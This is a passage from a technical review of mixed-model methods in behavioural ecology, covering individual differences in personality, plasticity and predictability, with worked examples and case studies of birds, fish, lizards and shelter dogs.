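The treatment of residual variance can change a study's conclusion, as it did for great tits in the Netherlands. Ramakers and colleagues examined how females adjust their laying date to spring temperature, using 4,890 broods from the Hoge Veluwe, a mainland site. When they assumed constant residual variance, the estimated slope variance was 0.168, and the model with different slopes for each female fitted much better than the one without. When they divided the years into nine temperature groups, each with its own residual variance, the estimated slope variance fell to 0.034, and they no longer needed different slopes to explain the data. On the island of Vlieland,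 with 5,250 broods, females differed in slope under every treatment of the residual variance, but the estimated slope variance ranged from 0.96 to 1.89.

Letting residual variance differ between environments can also overcorrect. In a study of sand lizards by Ljungström, Wapstra and Olsson, the slope variance in laying date dropped from 10.4 to 0 when the model gave each year its own residual variance. Ramakers and colleagues suspect that this model was too flexible for the amount of data, and that the best model lay somewhere between one shared residual variance and a separate one for each year. They suggest plotting the raw variance against the environment first, then comparing models that group the environments in different ways. If the slopes do not appear to differ, a simulation can show whether the study could have detected a difference. Residual variance can also differ between individuals,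 which requires the double hierarchical model.

### Using predicted values as data

After fitting the model, the software can list a predicted intercept and slope for each individual. These predictions, known as BLUPs (best linear unbiased predictors), are uncertain. A second analysis that uses them as data, for example to test whether more aggressive birds live longer, ignores that uncertainty. Houslay and Wilson (2017), in *Avoiding the misuse of BLUP in behavioural ecology*, illustrate this with two personality traits. Correlating the predictions from two separate models gave P = 0.0019, but estimating the correlation inside a single model, from the same data, gave P = 0.12 and a confidence interval that included zero. They list more than 30 papers that made this mistake, all published after a widely cited 2010 warning about it.

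Some older methods have the same fault, such as fitting a separate regression to each animal and analyzing the resulting slopes. If a bird was tested only in crowded conditions and chance makes its estimated slope too steep, extrapolating back to x = 0 makes its intercept too low. These errors alone create a negative correlation between intercept and slope. Brommer, Kontiainen and Pietiäinen (2012), in *Selection on plasticity of seasonal life-history traits*, add that separate regressions need a minimum number of records per animal, often four or five, so researchers who use them discard the animals that died young. That biases the sample if the question is how plasticity affects survival or reproduction.

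Plasticity can also be estimated with a difference score, the behavior in one environment minus the behavior in another. *Quantifying Glucocorticoid Plasticity Using Reaction Norm Approaches*, a review of research on stress hormones, criticizes such scores for mixing biological and non-biological information. In the invented population, the difference between one test at x = −2 and one at x = 2 has a variance of 6, of which 4 comes from differences in slope and 2 from scatter. If the tests are only one unit apart, slopes contribute 0.25 and scatter still contributes 2, so eight-ninths of the variance in the score is scatter.

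The remedy is to put both quantities into one model and estimate their covariance directly. The second variable need not have repeated measurements, so the model can include lifetime reproductive success as a single number per animal. Brommer and colleagues did this with 361 female Ural owls in Finland and found that selection acted on how steeply a female's clutch size fell with later laying. Such models need a lot of data. Houslay and Wilson argue that when one fails to produce a sensible answer, the data are probably insufficient for the question, and going back to the predicted values would only hide that. Predicted values are still useful for questions about particular individuals, such as which animals are boldest and should be used in a further experiment.

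### Units, floors and curves

The slope variance depends on the units of x. If V_S is 0.25 when x counts boxes, it is 1 when x counts pairs of boxes. Software sometimes changes the units without making this obvious. The program that Brommer and colleagues used rescales x to a mean of 0 and a minimum of −1, so one unit is the distance from the minimum to the mean. Schielzeth and Forstmeier recommend standardizing both x and y to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and reporting the variance of the slopes on that scale. In their zebra finches, the average standardized slope for egg size was 0.19 and the standard deviation among females was 0.23, so 95% of females should have slopes between −0.26 and 0.64. About a fifth would therefore lay smaller eggs as the sequence goes on, although the average female lays larger ones.

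Standardizing x also makes slopes harder to compare between studies that sample different ranges. If one team works at one to nine boxes and another at four to six, a standard deviation of x spans more boxes in the first study, so identical birds get different standardized slopes. Reporting the raw units as well solves this.

The units of y can matter even more. Suppose one bird goes from 2 attacks to 4 as density rises and another goes from 8 to 16. The second has a slope four times as steep, so in a model of the raw counts, aggressive birds will appear more plastic. On a logarithmic scale the slopes are identical, because both birds doubled their attacks. Models for counts usually work on a logarithmic scale, which *Estimating (Non)Linear Selection on Reaction Norms* (2025) describes as fitting the line on a transformed, latent scale, so choosing the model that suits the data can make an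 individual-by-environment interaction appear or disappear. Which scale is better depends on the question. Someone studying the injuries that birds cause might care about the number of attacks, while someone studying how birds perceive rivals might care about proportional change. Lines that cross are a safer finding, because a transformation that preserves the order of scores cannot undo a change in the ranking of expected scores.

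Floors and ceilings produce a similar problem. When density drops, aggressive birds attack less while birds that never attack stay at zero, so the lines converge and the intercept–slope correlation reflects the fact that the number of attacks cannot fall below zero. Scatter also shrinks near the floor, because a bird at zero can vary only upward. O'Dea and colleagues suspect that positive and negative fans are more likely when the population average is close to such a limit, and warn that the normal distribution then describes the scatter poorly.

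A straight line can fit individuals poorly even when the average response is straight. For example, an animal that scores 2, 5, 6, 5 and 2 across the five environments has a flat best-fitting line. The model therefore estimates no plasticity and treats all of the animal's orderly variation, a variance of 2.8, as scatter. The animal would look both unresponsive and unpredictable.

Brommer and colleagues dealt with this by giving each owl first its own slope, then its own curve, and checking at each step whether the fit improved. Individual slopes improved it strongly, and individual quadratic curves improved it further (P = 0.019), but cubic terms did not (P = 0.31). The yearly averages of clutch size and laying date showed no sign of a curve (P = 0.44), so checking only the population average would have missed the differences in shape. Each step up in complexity requires more data, because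 the quadratic terms add one variance and two covariances, and the cubic terms add another variance and three covariances. Smooth functions called splines can describe more complicated shapes, but they have similar data requirements.

### Treating each environment as a separate trait

The character-state model, Via and Lande's alternative to the line, treats a behavior as a separate trait in each environment. It estimates the variance of each trait and the covariance between every pair. If individuals do not differ in plasticity, the variances are equal and all the correlations are 1.

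With two environments, the two models are equivalent. Suppose researchers test the invented population only at x = −2 and x = 2. The separate-trait model gives variances of 2.8 and 1.2 and a covariance of 0, from which we can recover the example's original values of V_I, V_S and C. An individual's slope is the difference between its two expected scores divided by 4, so V_S = (2.8 + 1.2)/16 = 0.25. Its intercept is the average of the two scores, so V_I = (2.8 + 1.2)/4 = 1. The covariance between intercept and slope is C = (1.2 − 2.8)/8 = −0.2.

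The separate-trait model needs 15 variances and covariances for five environments and 55 for ten, while the straight-line model always needs three. But the separate-trait model assumes nothing about the shape of the reaction norm, and it works for environments that have no natural order, such as different kinds of predator. It can't predict behavior at a density that nobody tested. The straight-line model is usually the only practical choice for a continuous gradient with many values, but researchers can fit both models when there are only a handful of fixed conditions.

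A random-slope model and a separate-trait model can lead to different conclusions from the same data. *Habituation and individual variation in the endocrine stress response* reports hormone levels in guppies repeatedly exposed to the same stress. For the stress hormone cortisol, adding individual slopes did not significantly improve the fit (P = 0.13). In the separate-trait model, which treats each exposure as its own trait, differences among fish grew over successive exposures (P = 0.03), and the correlations between exposures were mostly positive but weak. A straight line may have been too rigid to capture how the fish habituated. However, the two P values are not very far apart, and the estimated correlation between intercept and slope was 0.88 with a standard error of 0.56, so the study probably had too little data to show which conclusion is right.

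Apart from model fit, Mitchell and Houslay prefer the separate-trait view because calling the intercept "personality" and the slope "plasticity" suggests two distinct things inside the animal, when they may be two numbers that describe one line. They also argue that natural selection often acts on what the animal does in a given environment. A bird in a crowded wood gains or loses by how hard it attacks there, however it would have behaved elsewhere. The argument is persuasive when animals meet a few distinct situations, but weaker when the response itself matters, as in learning, or when the aim is to predict behavior under new conditions. A researcher who fits a line can still report the results for each environment, since either model's estimates give the expected behavior and variance at any tested x.

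The same reasoning applies to correlations between different behaviors. If aggression and boldness each have their own line, their covariance at x is

K₀ + (K₁ + K₂)x + K₃x²

where K₀ is the covariance between the two intercepts, K₁ and K₂ are those between the intercept of one behavior and the slope of the other, and K₃ is the covariance between the two slopes. Two behaviors can therefore go together in one environment and be unrelated in another. Mitchell and Houslay cite a study of blue tits in which docility was related to breathing rate during handling in nestlings but not in adults. In guppies under simulated predation risk, by contrast, the relations among several movement behaviors stayed much the same, although individual fish changed places, with cross-environment correlations as low as 0.42.

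## Measuring how predictable each individual is

The random-slope model describes the scatter of birds A and B with a single number, V_e, although B's scores vary far more than A's.

Scatter in an animal's behavior can matter to it as much as the average. Suppose two lizards both flee, on average, when a predator is 10 meters away, and a predator that gets within 5 meters catches its prey. If their fleeing distances are normally distributed, a lizard with a standard deviation of 2 meters is caught in 0.6% of approaches, and one with a standard deviation of 4 meters is caught in 11%. Mitchell, Beckmann and Biro (2021) note in *Understanding the unexplained* that the average behavior is enough to calculate the average consequence only when the two have a straight-line relationship. Here they don't, because the chance of being caught jumps from 0 to 100% at 5 meters.

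Besides erratic behavior, residual variance includes measurement error and the effects of unrecorded conditions and changes in the animal's internal state. Measurement error can differ among individuals if, as O'Dea and colleagues suggest, observers record small or very active animals less precisely. As examples of internal changes, a mouse's activity changes over an estrous cycle of three to four days, and an animal's energy reserves change over hours or days.

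Some of the scatter seems to reflect lasting differences between individuals. In mosquitofish studied over months and wild agama lizards studied across seasons, the same animals remained the more variable ones. The amount of scatter is also partly inherited in some species, including yellow-bellied marmots, for which Martin et al. (2017) had 11,389 measurements of docility from 1,576 animals.

### A second equation for the scatter

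The double hierarchical model keeps the random-slope equation for expected behavior and adds an equation for the residual variance:

ln(V_e) = v₀ + P + v₁x

Here v₀ is the logarithm of the residual variance of a typical individual at x = 0, and P is one individual's deviation from v₀. The coefficient v₁ describes how residual variance changes along the gradient for the whole population. *Quantifying the predictability of behaviour* (Cleasby, Nakagawa and Schielzeth, 2015) helped introduce this model to behavioral ecologists, although animal breeders and other researchers had used it earlier.

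The logarithm keeps the variance positive for any value of P, and it means that adding to P multiplies the variance. Suppose v₀ is 0, so a typical individual has a residual variance of 1, and P has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the population. An individual one standard deviation above average has a residual variance of e^0.5 = 1.65, and an individual one standard deviation below has e^−0.5 = 0.61. The less predictable individual therefore has e¹, or about 2.7, times the residual variance of the more predictable one. Because the distribution of variances is skewed, the population's average variance is about 1.13, slightly above the typical individual's.

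The model treats I, S and P as draws from one joint normal distribution, so it estimates three variances and three covariances. With b₀, b₁, v₀ and v₁, it has ten unknowns, compared with six in the random-slope model. Some earlier researchers instead extracted the residuals from an ordinary mixed model and analyzed them separately, but this works badly when samples are small or uneven. Others estimated a separate residual variance for every individual, which uses many parameters and does not directly estimate how much individuals differ in predictability.

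Papers and software differ in how they write the second equation. O'Dea and colleagues model the logarithm of the residual variance, while Cleasby and colleagues model the logarithm of the residual standard deviation, as the widely used program brms does by default. Because the variance is the square of the standard deviation, deviations are half as large on the log standard deviation scale. If the reported spread is 0.5 on the log variance scale, individuals one standard deviation above average have 2.7 times the residual variance of individuals one standard deviation below. The same spread on the log standard deviation scale means 7.4 times the variance.

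### How many tests of each individual

A variance takes more data to estimate than an average. Suppose a researcher tests two equally predictable birds five times each under the same conditions. By luck alone, there is a 36% chance that one bird's scores will have at least 2.7 times the variance of the other's. With ten tests each, the chance is about 15%, and with twenty it is under 4%.

The double hierarchical model allows for this by shrinking the individual estimates toward the average, but it still needs enough data. For simple cases, Mitchell, Fanson and colleagues (2016), in *Towards powerful experimental and statistical approaches to study intraindividual variability*, recommend at least about 50 individuals with 10 tests each, and they knew of no earlier study that had met this standard. Their own study had 104 male guppies with about 15 tests each. Adding slopes, or testing whether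 differences in predictability last over time, requires more data. Automatic tracking can provide the repeated measurements. For example, *Harvest and natural predation shape selection for behavioural predictability* fitted the model to satellite tracks of wild turkeys.

### How much individuals differ

For their 2021 paper, Mitchell, Beckmann and Biro collected 39 datasets with at least 20 individuals and five measurements of each, and reanalyzed the raw data where necessary. The species ranged from hermit crabs to baboons and included shelter dogs. Their models accounted first for individual differences in level and, where possible, in responses to time or context.

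They summarized each of 64 estimates with the coefficient of variation in predictability, CV_P. This is the standard deviation of the individuals' residual standard deviations, divided by their average. If ω is the spread of individuals on the log standard deviation scale, then

CV_P = √(exp(ω²) − 1)

In the example above, P has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the variance scale, so ω is 0.25 and CV_P is 0.25. This is close to the overall estimate of 0.26 (95% credible interval 0.21 to 0.31). The following table converts several values into the ratio of residual variances between an individual one standard deviation above average and one a standard deviation below:

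| Case | CV_P | Ratio of residual variances |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest estimate | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| Overall estimate | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| Guppies in the 2016 study | 0.43 | about 5 |
| Largest estimate | 0.76 | 15 |

Individuals nearly always differ in scatter, but the size of the difference varies widely. Many estimates of CV_P were below 0.25, which Mitchell and colleagues say can be difficult to distinguish from no difference. They found the datasets through an informal search, partly by following citations to earlier work, and describe their combined estimates as only indicative. Behavior had a higher average CV_P than physiological traits (0.27 against 0.17), but the interval for the difference included zero.

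The guppy study shows what a good estimate requires. A single observer counted how many grid lines each isolated fish crossed in two minutes. Each fish had three weekly bursts of about five tests. The model gave each fish its own average in each burst, so becoming more active from week to week did not make a fish look erratic. After this adjustment, CV_P was 0.43, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.53. Fish two standard deviations above and below the average predictability would differ 28-fold in residual variance.

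### Correlations with level and slope

The correlation between I and P describes whether individuals with high intercepts also vary more. Its sign is easy to misread, because a high P means low predictability. In the guppies, the correlation between average activity and residual variability was −0.34, so more active fish tended to be more predictable. O'Dea and colleagues prefer to multiply such correlations by −1, so they would report a correlation of +0.34 between activity and predictability. Boldness can add another reversal, because researchers often measure it as the time an animal takes to emerge after a fright, which gives bold animals low scores.

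There is no good evidence for a general rule about which personalities are predictable. O'Dea and colleagues give reasons why risk-taking animals might be either less or more predictable than others. Being variable is risky, so risk-takers might also be unpredictable. But an animal living near the limit of what it can survive may need to be precise, since one large deviation could kill it. In the 2021 reanalysis, bolder individuals tended to be more variable (r = 0.24, interval −0.01 to 0.47) and more active ones slightly less so (r = −0.15, interval −0.34 to 0.05), but both intervals include zero and the direction differed between studies. *Phylogenetic meta-analysis reveals system-specific behavioural type–behavioural predictability correlations* also reanalyzed raw data on activity and risk-taking, and likewise found that the correlation depends on the system.

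The correlation can also depend on how researchers transform the scores. Suppose one bird makes 2, 4 and 8 attacks in three tests and another makes 8, 16 and 32. The second bird is more aggressive, and its scores have 16 times the variance, so it looks much less predictable. Taking logarithms of the scores makes the variances equal. Mitchell, Fanson and colleagues used logarithms because their data were counts, and the variance of counts usually rises with their average. They advise against trying many transformations and keeping the one that makes the data look most normal, because repeating the experiment could lead to a different choice and a different correlation.

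The correlation between S and P shows whether individuals with above-average slopes scatter more. To find out whether more responsive individuals are less predictable, researchers need the size of each individual's own slope, |b₁ + S|, for the same reasons that apply to correlations with the intercept. More responsive individuals could plausibly be less predictable because animals respond to the environment as they perceive it, so the same error in perception would produce more scatter in a bird with a steep slope than in one with a flat slope.

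Individuals that are unpredictable in one behavior might also be unpredictable in others. Mitchell and colleagues had 19 estimates of this correlation from eight studies, with an average of only 0.14 (interval −0.02 to 0.29). Some of the estimates compared closely linked measures, such as two aspects of metabolism, which would raise the correlation even if individuals had no general tendency to be unpredictable.

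### Predictability that changes with the environment

If v₁ is 0.3, each extra unit of x multiplies everyone's residual variance by e^0.3 = 1.35. Hermit crabs became less predictable in this way when researchers exposed them to signs of a predator, and they also took longer on average to emerge from their shells.

Individuals may also differ in how much their scatter changes. O'Dea and colleagues call this stochastic malleability and suggest estimating it by adding a second deviation, M, to the equation:

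ln(V_e) = v₀ + P + (v₁ + M)x

For example, suppose the logarithm of residual variance is 0 + 0.5x for A and 3.2 − 0.3x for B. With five occupied boxes (x = 0), A's residual variance is 1 and B's is about 25. With nine (x = 4), both are about 7.4. Whether A is more predictable than B therefore depends on where x is set to zero, as personality comparisons do when slopes differ.

Learning could produce differences in malleability. An animal in an unfamiliar place might try many behaviors before settling on the one that works best, and some individuals would settle faster than others. But measuring these differences requires enough tests of every individual in each environment to estimate its variance there. O'Dea and colleagues say that simulations are still needed to determine how many tests are enough, and their own dataset was unsuitable for the purpose.

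### An experiment with stress hormones in chickens

In *Behavioural predictability in chickens in response to anxiogenic stimuli*, Stingo-Hirmas, Rönnegård and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mother's stress hormones affect how predictable her offspring are. They implanted 15 hens with pellets that slowly released corticosterone, the main stress hormone in birds, and 9 hens with placebo pellets. They used only eggs laid from the fourth day onward, by which time the treated hens' eggs were lighter.

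Each chick spent five minutes alone in an unfamiliar arena on each of 16 days, eight of them starting at one week of age and eight after sexual maturity. A computer tracked how far it walked and how long it stayed near the edge, which researchers take as a sign of anxiety. The second equation included the mother's treatment, so its coefficient is the difference in log residual variance between the two groups of offspring:

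| Behavior | Effect of maternal corticosterone on the average | Effect on log residual variance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance walked | 0.06 ± 0.15 | −0.46 ± 0.13 |
| Time near the edge | −0.36 ± 0.10 | −0.22 ± 0.17 |

The average distance was about the same in both groups, but the residual variance was 37% lower in the offspring of treated hens (e^−0.46 ≈ 0.63). A researcher comparing only the averages would have concluded that the hormone had no effect on walking. Offspring of treated hens also spent less time near the edge, the opposite of what the usual view of prenatal stress predicts.

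Stingo-Hirmas and colleagues conclude that the effect on predictability is specific to walking, but the evidence for this is weak. The residual variance of time near the edge was also about 20% lower in the treated group, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out no effect. The estimates for walking and time near the edge differ by 0.24, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.21 if the estimates are independent.

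The groups were also small. The article reports 54 offspring in total, although its subgroup counts add up to 71, and only 17 came from treated hens. Those 17 had just six mothers, because the treatment reduced both laying and hatching. Perhaps only the sturdiest embryos hatched, in which case the survivors would differ from the placebo group for reasons other than the hormone's direct effect. The analysis used scores that had gone through a rank-based transformation, so the 37% refers to the transformed scale, not to meters walked.

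Neither average behavior nor predictability correlated significantly between the two ages, and Stingo-Hirmas and colleagues conclude that early differences do not last into adulthood. Eight tests at each age are too few to be sure of this for predictability. Even if P never changed and had a standard deviation of 0.5, estimates from two sets of eight tests would be expected to correlate at only about 0.4. The adults were also tested in a much larger arena with a different floor.

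### Missing predictors

A missing predictor can make individuals differ a lot in residual variance. Bird B, for example, would look erratic to a researcher who never counted the occupied boxes. Suppose two birds both have a true residual variance of 1 and respond to temperature, which nobody recorded. If temperature has a variance of 1 and the birds' slopes are 0.5 and 1.5, their measured residual variances will be 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 and 1 + 1.5² = 3.25. The ratio of 2.6 is close to the 2.8 in the table above, although these birds differ only in plasticity. Birds with equal slopes would also differ in residual variance if one experienced more variable temperatures. Fitting a straight line to a curved response has the same effect, as with the animal that scored 2, 5, 6, 5 and 2.

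Stingo-Hirmas and colleagues consider this explanation for their result and call it the "incomplete model hypothesis", which they take from *The biology hidden inside residual within-individual phenotypic variation* (2015). The offspring of treated hens might have been less sensitive to some unrecorded condition, or their responses over repeated tests might have been closer to a straight line. The chickens also walked less as they got used to the arena, and the model included only the average decline, so any differences in how fast individuals got used to it went into the residual variance. Giving each bird its own slope over days would test this, although eight tests per age are few for estimating those slopes.

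Mitchell and colleagues found that individuals differed less in their scatter in field studies, where CV_P was 57% of its value in laboratory studies (interval 38% to 84%). If missing predictors were the main cause of these differences, the differences should be larger in the field, where researchers control less. They suggest that unrecorded conditions in the field affect all individuals similarly, which adds the same amount to everyone's residual variance. For example, adding 2 to residual variances of 0.5 and 1.4 gives 2.5 and 3.4, and the ratio falls from 2.8 to about 1.4.

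This is evidence against the idea that poor experimental control produces most of the differences, but it is limited because field and laboratory studies measured different behaviors. Field studies of boldness typically recorded how close a threat came before the animal fled, while laboratory studies recorded how long the animal took to emerge from shelter. Controlling laboratory conditions also doesn't remove variation in hormones, hunger and other internal variables.

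Researchers can take several further precautions, none of which is sufficient alone:

- Giving individuals their own slopes, and their own averages in each burst of tests, removes responses to known variables and slow changes of any shape. It does not remove responses to conditions that change within a burst.
- Holding conditions constant limits the external variables that could be missing. In the guppy study, the temperature that a typical fish experienced varied by only 0.65°C over the whole experiment.
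- Plotting each individual's residuals in the order of testing, and against any variable on record, can reveal a trend or a curve that the model missed.
- Measuring predictability again months later shows whether the differences are more than luck. But a bird that always responds steeply to temperature will look unpredictable both times, so consistency does not rule out a missing predictor. Heritability does not rule it out either, because slopes can be inherited.

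Predictability depends partly on what the researcher has recorded. Part of the scatter in a language model's behavior is known to come from the random sampling of its output, which the researcher can repeat with exactly the same prompt. No two tests of an animal are identical, so a researcher can reduce the unexplained scatter but cannot show that what remains is random.

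## Results from birds, fish and dogs

Staff at Battersea Dogs and Cats Home, a British animal shelter, record how each dog reacts to people it has never met. In *Modelling personality, plasticity and predictability in shelter dogs*, Goold and Newberry (2017) fitted a double hierarchical model to these records to estimate level, slope and scatter at the same time. Few researchers have done this for any species.

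### Shelter dogs meeting strangers

The data are 19,281 records of 3,263 dogs at three centers during their first month in the shelter. That is about six records per dog, though some dogs had only one and others had 22. Staff chose one of 13 codes for each meeting, and Goold and Newberry merged these into six ordered categories: friendly, excitable, independent, submissive, "amber" (mostly tense or avoidant dogs) and "red" (including dogs that growled or snapped). A high score means an unsociable dog. The gradient was days since arrival, with zero at the average, about day 8.

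Nearly two-thirds of the records were "friendly", so the scores are far from normally distributed. The model therefore assumes that each meeting has a value on a hidden, continuous scale of unsociability, and that staff record "friendly" when the value is below 1.5, with higher cut-offs for the other categories. Each dog has its own level, slope, curve and scatter on this scale. For a typical dog, the estimates imply a 50% chance of a friendly meeting on arrival, 67% on day 8 and 75% on day 15.

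| Quantity (slopes are per 7.5 days) | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope | −0.63 | −0.77 to −0.50 |
| Standard deviation of dogs' levels at day 8 | 1.29 | 1.18 to 1.41 |
| Standard deviation of dogs' slopes | 0.56 | 0.47 to 0.65 |
| Coefficient of variation in predictability (CV_P) | 0.64 | 0.58 to 0.70 |
| Repeatability on arrival | 0.22 | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| Repeatability on day 8 | 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.38 |
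| Repeatability on day 15 | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.37 |
| Correlation between expected behavior on arrival and on day 15 | 0.51 | 0.35 to 0.68 |
| Correlation between expected behavior on days 8 and 15 | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The dogs differed in personality, plasticity and predictability. On day 8, a dog one standard deviation less sociable than average had a 40% chance of a friendly meeting, while a dog one standard deviation more sociable had an 87% chance. The average dog was becoming more sociable, but if slopes are normally distributed, about 13% of dogs were becoming less sociable. The CV_P of 0.64 is more than double the 0.26 that Mitchell and colleagues got when they combined many species. At 0.64, a dog one standard deviation less predictable than average has about ten times the residual variance of a dog one standard deviation more predictable.

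Goold and Newberry also built the model up in steps and estimated how well each version would predict new data, using a score in which lower is better. Giving each dog its own level lowered the score by 4,168 points. Adding individual slopes and curves, which describe how each dog was changing, lowered it by another 637. Adding individual scatter, which describes how erratic each dog was, improved the predictions more, lowering the score by a further 1,657.

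A single average per dog would hide how much the dogs' ranking changes in the first week. Expected behavior on arrival correlates with expected behavior on day 15 at 0.51, so about one pair of dogs in three changes order over that period, but only one in ten does so between days 8 and 15. Single records also contain scatter, so one record on arrival should correlate with one record on day 15 at only about 0.14 on the hidden scale. Waiting until day 8 for the first record raises this correlation to 0.31, and averaging four records from around day 8 raises it to 0.44. Goold and Newberry advise shelters that use one-off tests to run them as late as possible. However, their estimates suggest that waiting one week is enough, and that repeating the test then helps more than waiting longer.

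Some of the scatter comes from the observers. When 93 staff members watched videos of dogs, they chose the correct code 66% of the time on average, and only 55% put an aggressive dog in the red group. Staff also tended to make a second record on the same day when something more serious had happened, and Goold and Newberry kept the worst code for each day. The surroundings also had an effect. The average slope was steeper at the London center than at the Old Windsor center by 0.70, which is more than the standard deviation among dogs. The model included the center, but a researcher who pooled the data without recording the center would have attributed the difference to the dogs.

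Hidden values are hard to estimate for the most sociable dogs. A dog with six friendly records could have a hidden value of 0 with little scatter or −3 with more scatter, because both produce the same records. Data from the rest of the population determine which estimate the model gives. Estimates of how much the friendliest dogs change therefore depend more on the model's assumptions than estimates for dogs with varied records do.

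### House sparrows feeding their young

*Individual variation in parental care reaction norms* (2011) examines how often male and female house sparrows bring food to the nest across several gradients at once: the number of nestlings, their age, the date, the time of day and how often the partner visits. The repeatability of the visit rate was only 0.11, far below the average of 0.37 for behavior in general, and it fell further, but not to zero, after the model accounted for differences in the birds' circumstances. Visit rate was a poor guide to how a parent usually behaves, partly because it depended on the brood.

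Males changed their visit rate with brood size and time of day, while females changed theirs with nestling age and date. Both sexes visited more when their partner visited more. Each parent may be responding to the other, but a good day for catching insects would also raise both birds' rates, so the partner's visit rate is a harder gradient to interpret than nestling age.

Parent birds differed in how steeply their visit rates changed with nestling age and with their partner's visits. Parents with high visit rates also responded more positively as the nestlings grew, and males with high visit rates responded more positively to their partner's visits. Averaging each parent's visits would miss these differences in response and bias the comparison against birds that the researcher happened to watch when their nestlings were young.

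*The Causes and Consequences of Individual Variation in Parental Care Behavior* (Wetzel, 2013) fitted reaction norms to 298 house sparrows in Kentucky and found that the parents' reaction norms predicted their nestlings' growth rate, size and strength of immune response. These traits in turn raised the nestlings' chances of surviving and joining the breeding population.

A follow-up study, *Biological links between personality and plasticity* (2023), used videos of marked parents from the first nine days of nestling life. Level and slope were positively correlated at the median nestling age but not at hatching. The earlier formula for moving zero explains this difference. If the covariance between intercept and slope is 0 at hatching, then at age m it is m × V_S, which is positive whenever slopes differ. Suppose (with invented numbers) that parents have an intercept variance of 1 at hatching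 and a slope variance of 0.04 per day squared. By day 5, the variance in level is 1 + 25 × 0.04 = 2 and the covariance is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, which gives a correlation of 0.71. The correlation arises mainly because parents with steeper slopes have increased their feeding more by day 5. The study therefore attributes the birds' individuality mainly to their plasticity.

### Sticklebacks in an unfamiliar environment

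Dingemanse, Barber and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative genetics of behavioural reaction norms*, tested more than 1,000 three-spined sticklebacks from several populations. They measured how much each fish explored an unfamiliar environment and how this changed over the next few hours. They interpreted the change as the fish adjusting to falling novelty and risk. Time is an indirect measure of both, since a fish may also get hungry or tired.

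The researchers knew how the fish were related, so they could estimate how much of the variation was inherited. If full siblings resemble each other more than half-siblings do, and half-siblings more than unrelated fish, this suggests that genes contribute to the trait. The same reasoning applies to slopes and to the genetic correlation, which is the correlation between the inherited parts of the intercept and the slope. Average exploration and its change over time were both partly heritable, but the genetic correlation between them was positive in some populations and negative in others.

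The correlation between intercept and slope in the fish's observed behavior was a poor guide to the genetic correlation, and the two can even have opposite signs. Suppose 30% of the variance in both intercept and slope is inherited, the genetic correlation is −0.5, and the correlation between the non-inherited parts is +0.4. The observed correlation is then 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.7 × 0.4 = +0.13. A researcher who saw only the observed correlation would expect selection for more exploratory fish to raise the average slope in later generations, but this selection would lower it.

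Average exploration scores could have shown that the fish differed and that the differences ran in families, but not that selection on exploration would change the fish's plasticity, in opposite directions in different populations. The sign of the genetic correlation between exploration and plasticity also shows on which side of zero the reaction norms are closest together, so the populations differ in when their fish are genetically most alike.

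Environment and ancestry can also change how much inherited variation appears. In *Individual experience and evolutionary history of predation affect expression of heritable variation*, Dingemanse, Van der Plas and colleagues (2009) raised stickleback families from one population that lived alongside predatory fish and one that did not, and varied the young fish's experience of predators. Both affected how much heritable variation the fish expressed. *Non-consumptive effects of predation* (2020) describes an experiment that manipulated how much danger sticklebacks perceived and revealed genetic variation in plasticity.

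### Whether individuals reliably differ in slope

Nobody appears to have combined estimates of individual slopes in a meta-analysis, as Bell and colleagues did for repeatability. Individual studies give mixed results:

| Animals | Behavior and gradient | Did slopes differ? | High intercept goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter dogs | Unsociability over days in the shelter | Yes | Flatter lines |
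| House sparrows | Feeding visits as nestlings age | Yes | Steeper rise, except at hatching |
| Sticklebacks | Exploration over a few hours | Yes, partly inherited | Depends on the population |
| White-footed mice | Distance moved over a 10-minute test | Yes | Lower slopes |
| A wild songbird | Laying date against the date buds open | Yes | No clear pattern |
| House sparrows | Reaction to unfamiliar objects over repeated trials | No evidence | |
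| Cunner, a marine fish | Daytime activity as water cools | No, or only borderline | |
| Great tits | Hissing over the nesting cycle | Not supported | |

The mouse data come from Kermany (2020), *Personality, Plasticity and Predictability in Wild White-footed Mice*, and the laying dates from *Individual variation in reaction norms but no directional selection in reproductive plasticity*. *Foraging sparrows exhibit individual differences* reports that the second set of sparrows got used to new objects and differed consistently in how long they took to approach food, but did not detectably differ in how fast they got used to the objects. So one species can show clear differences in slope for one behavior and no detectable differences for another.

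*Among-individual variation in thermal plasticity of fish metabolic rates* measured metabolic rate and activity in the same cunner. The researchers cooled the fish from 14°C to 2°C in two experiments, first at 0.12°C per day and later at 2°C per day. Individuals clearly differed in how strongly their metabolic rates responded to cooling, but differed little in how their activity responded. They did differ in activity level, as fish that were more active in one experiment also tended to be more active in the other, with a correlation of 0.42 (interval 0.11 to 0.72).

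Some of the negative results may come from small samples, since van de Pol found that studies without slope differences had far fewer observations. Some of the positive results may come from uneven scatter, as in the Hoge Veluwe great tits. The dog study partly guards against uneven scatter by estimating each dog's scatter, but it assumes that this scatter stays the same throughout the dog's month in the shelter. The evidence supports expecting slope differences in many behaviors without assuming them in any particular one.

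Even when animals differ in their slopes, those differences may not last. In Kermany's mice, the repeatability of the slope across tests was 0.23, compared with 0.39 for the intercept. The sparrows' slopes were "modestly" repeatable from one breeding attempt to the next. *Individual differences in song plasticity in response to social stimuli* (2022) reports moderate repeatability in how male birds changed their songs, but the intervals were wide and few birds were recorded more than once. An animal's slope seems less stable than its level, although slopes are harder to estimate.

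### Whether level and slope go together

The correlation between intercept and slope has no consistent sign. It was +0.38 in the dogs (interval 0.24 to 0.50) and −0.51 in the mice. For the songbird's laying dates it was about +0.13, and the interval for the covariance includes zero. The meaning of the sign also depends on how the average animal changed. The average dog's unsociability fell over time, so a positive correlation means that unsociable dogs changed less. Mice usually move less as they get used to an arena. If Kermany's mice did, the negative correlation means that active mice slowed down the most.

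It is more useful to compare where along the gradient individuals are most alike. For the dogs, the covariance between intercept and slope is about 0.27 at day 8, and the slope variance is about 0.31. If we ignore the curves, the lines are closest together at −0.27/0.31 = −0.9 standard units from day 8, which is about day 1. The sparrows show no correlation at hatching, so their lines may also be closest together near the start. Perhaps a strange kennel affects most dogs similarly, and newly hatched chicks need so little food that parents have little room to differ. The mice, by contrast, became more alike as the test went on.

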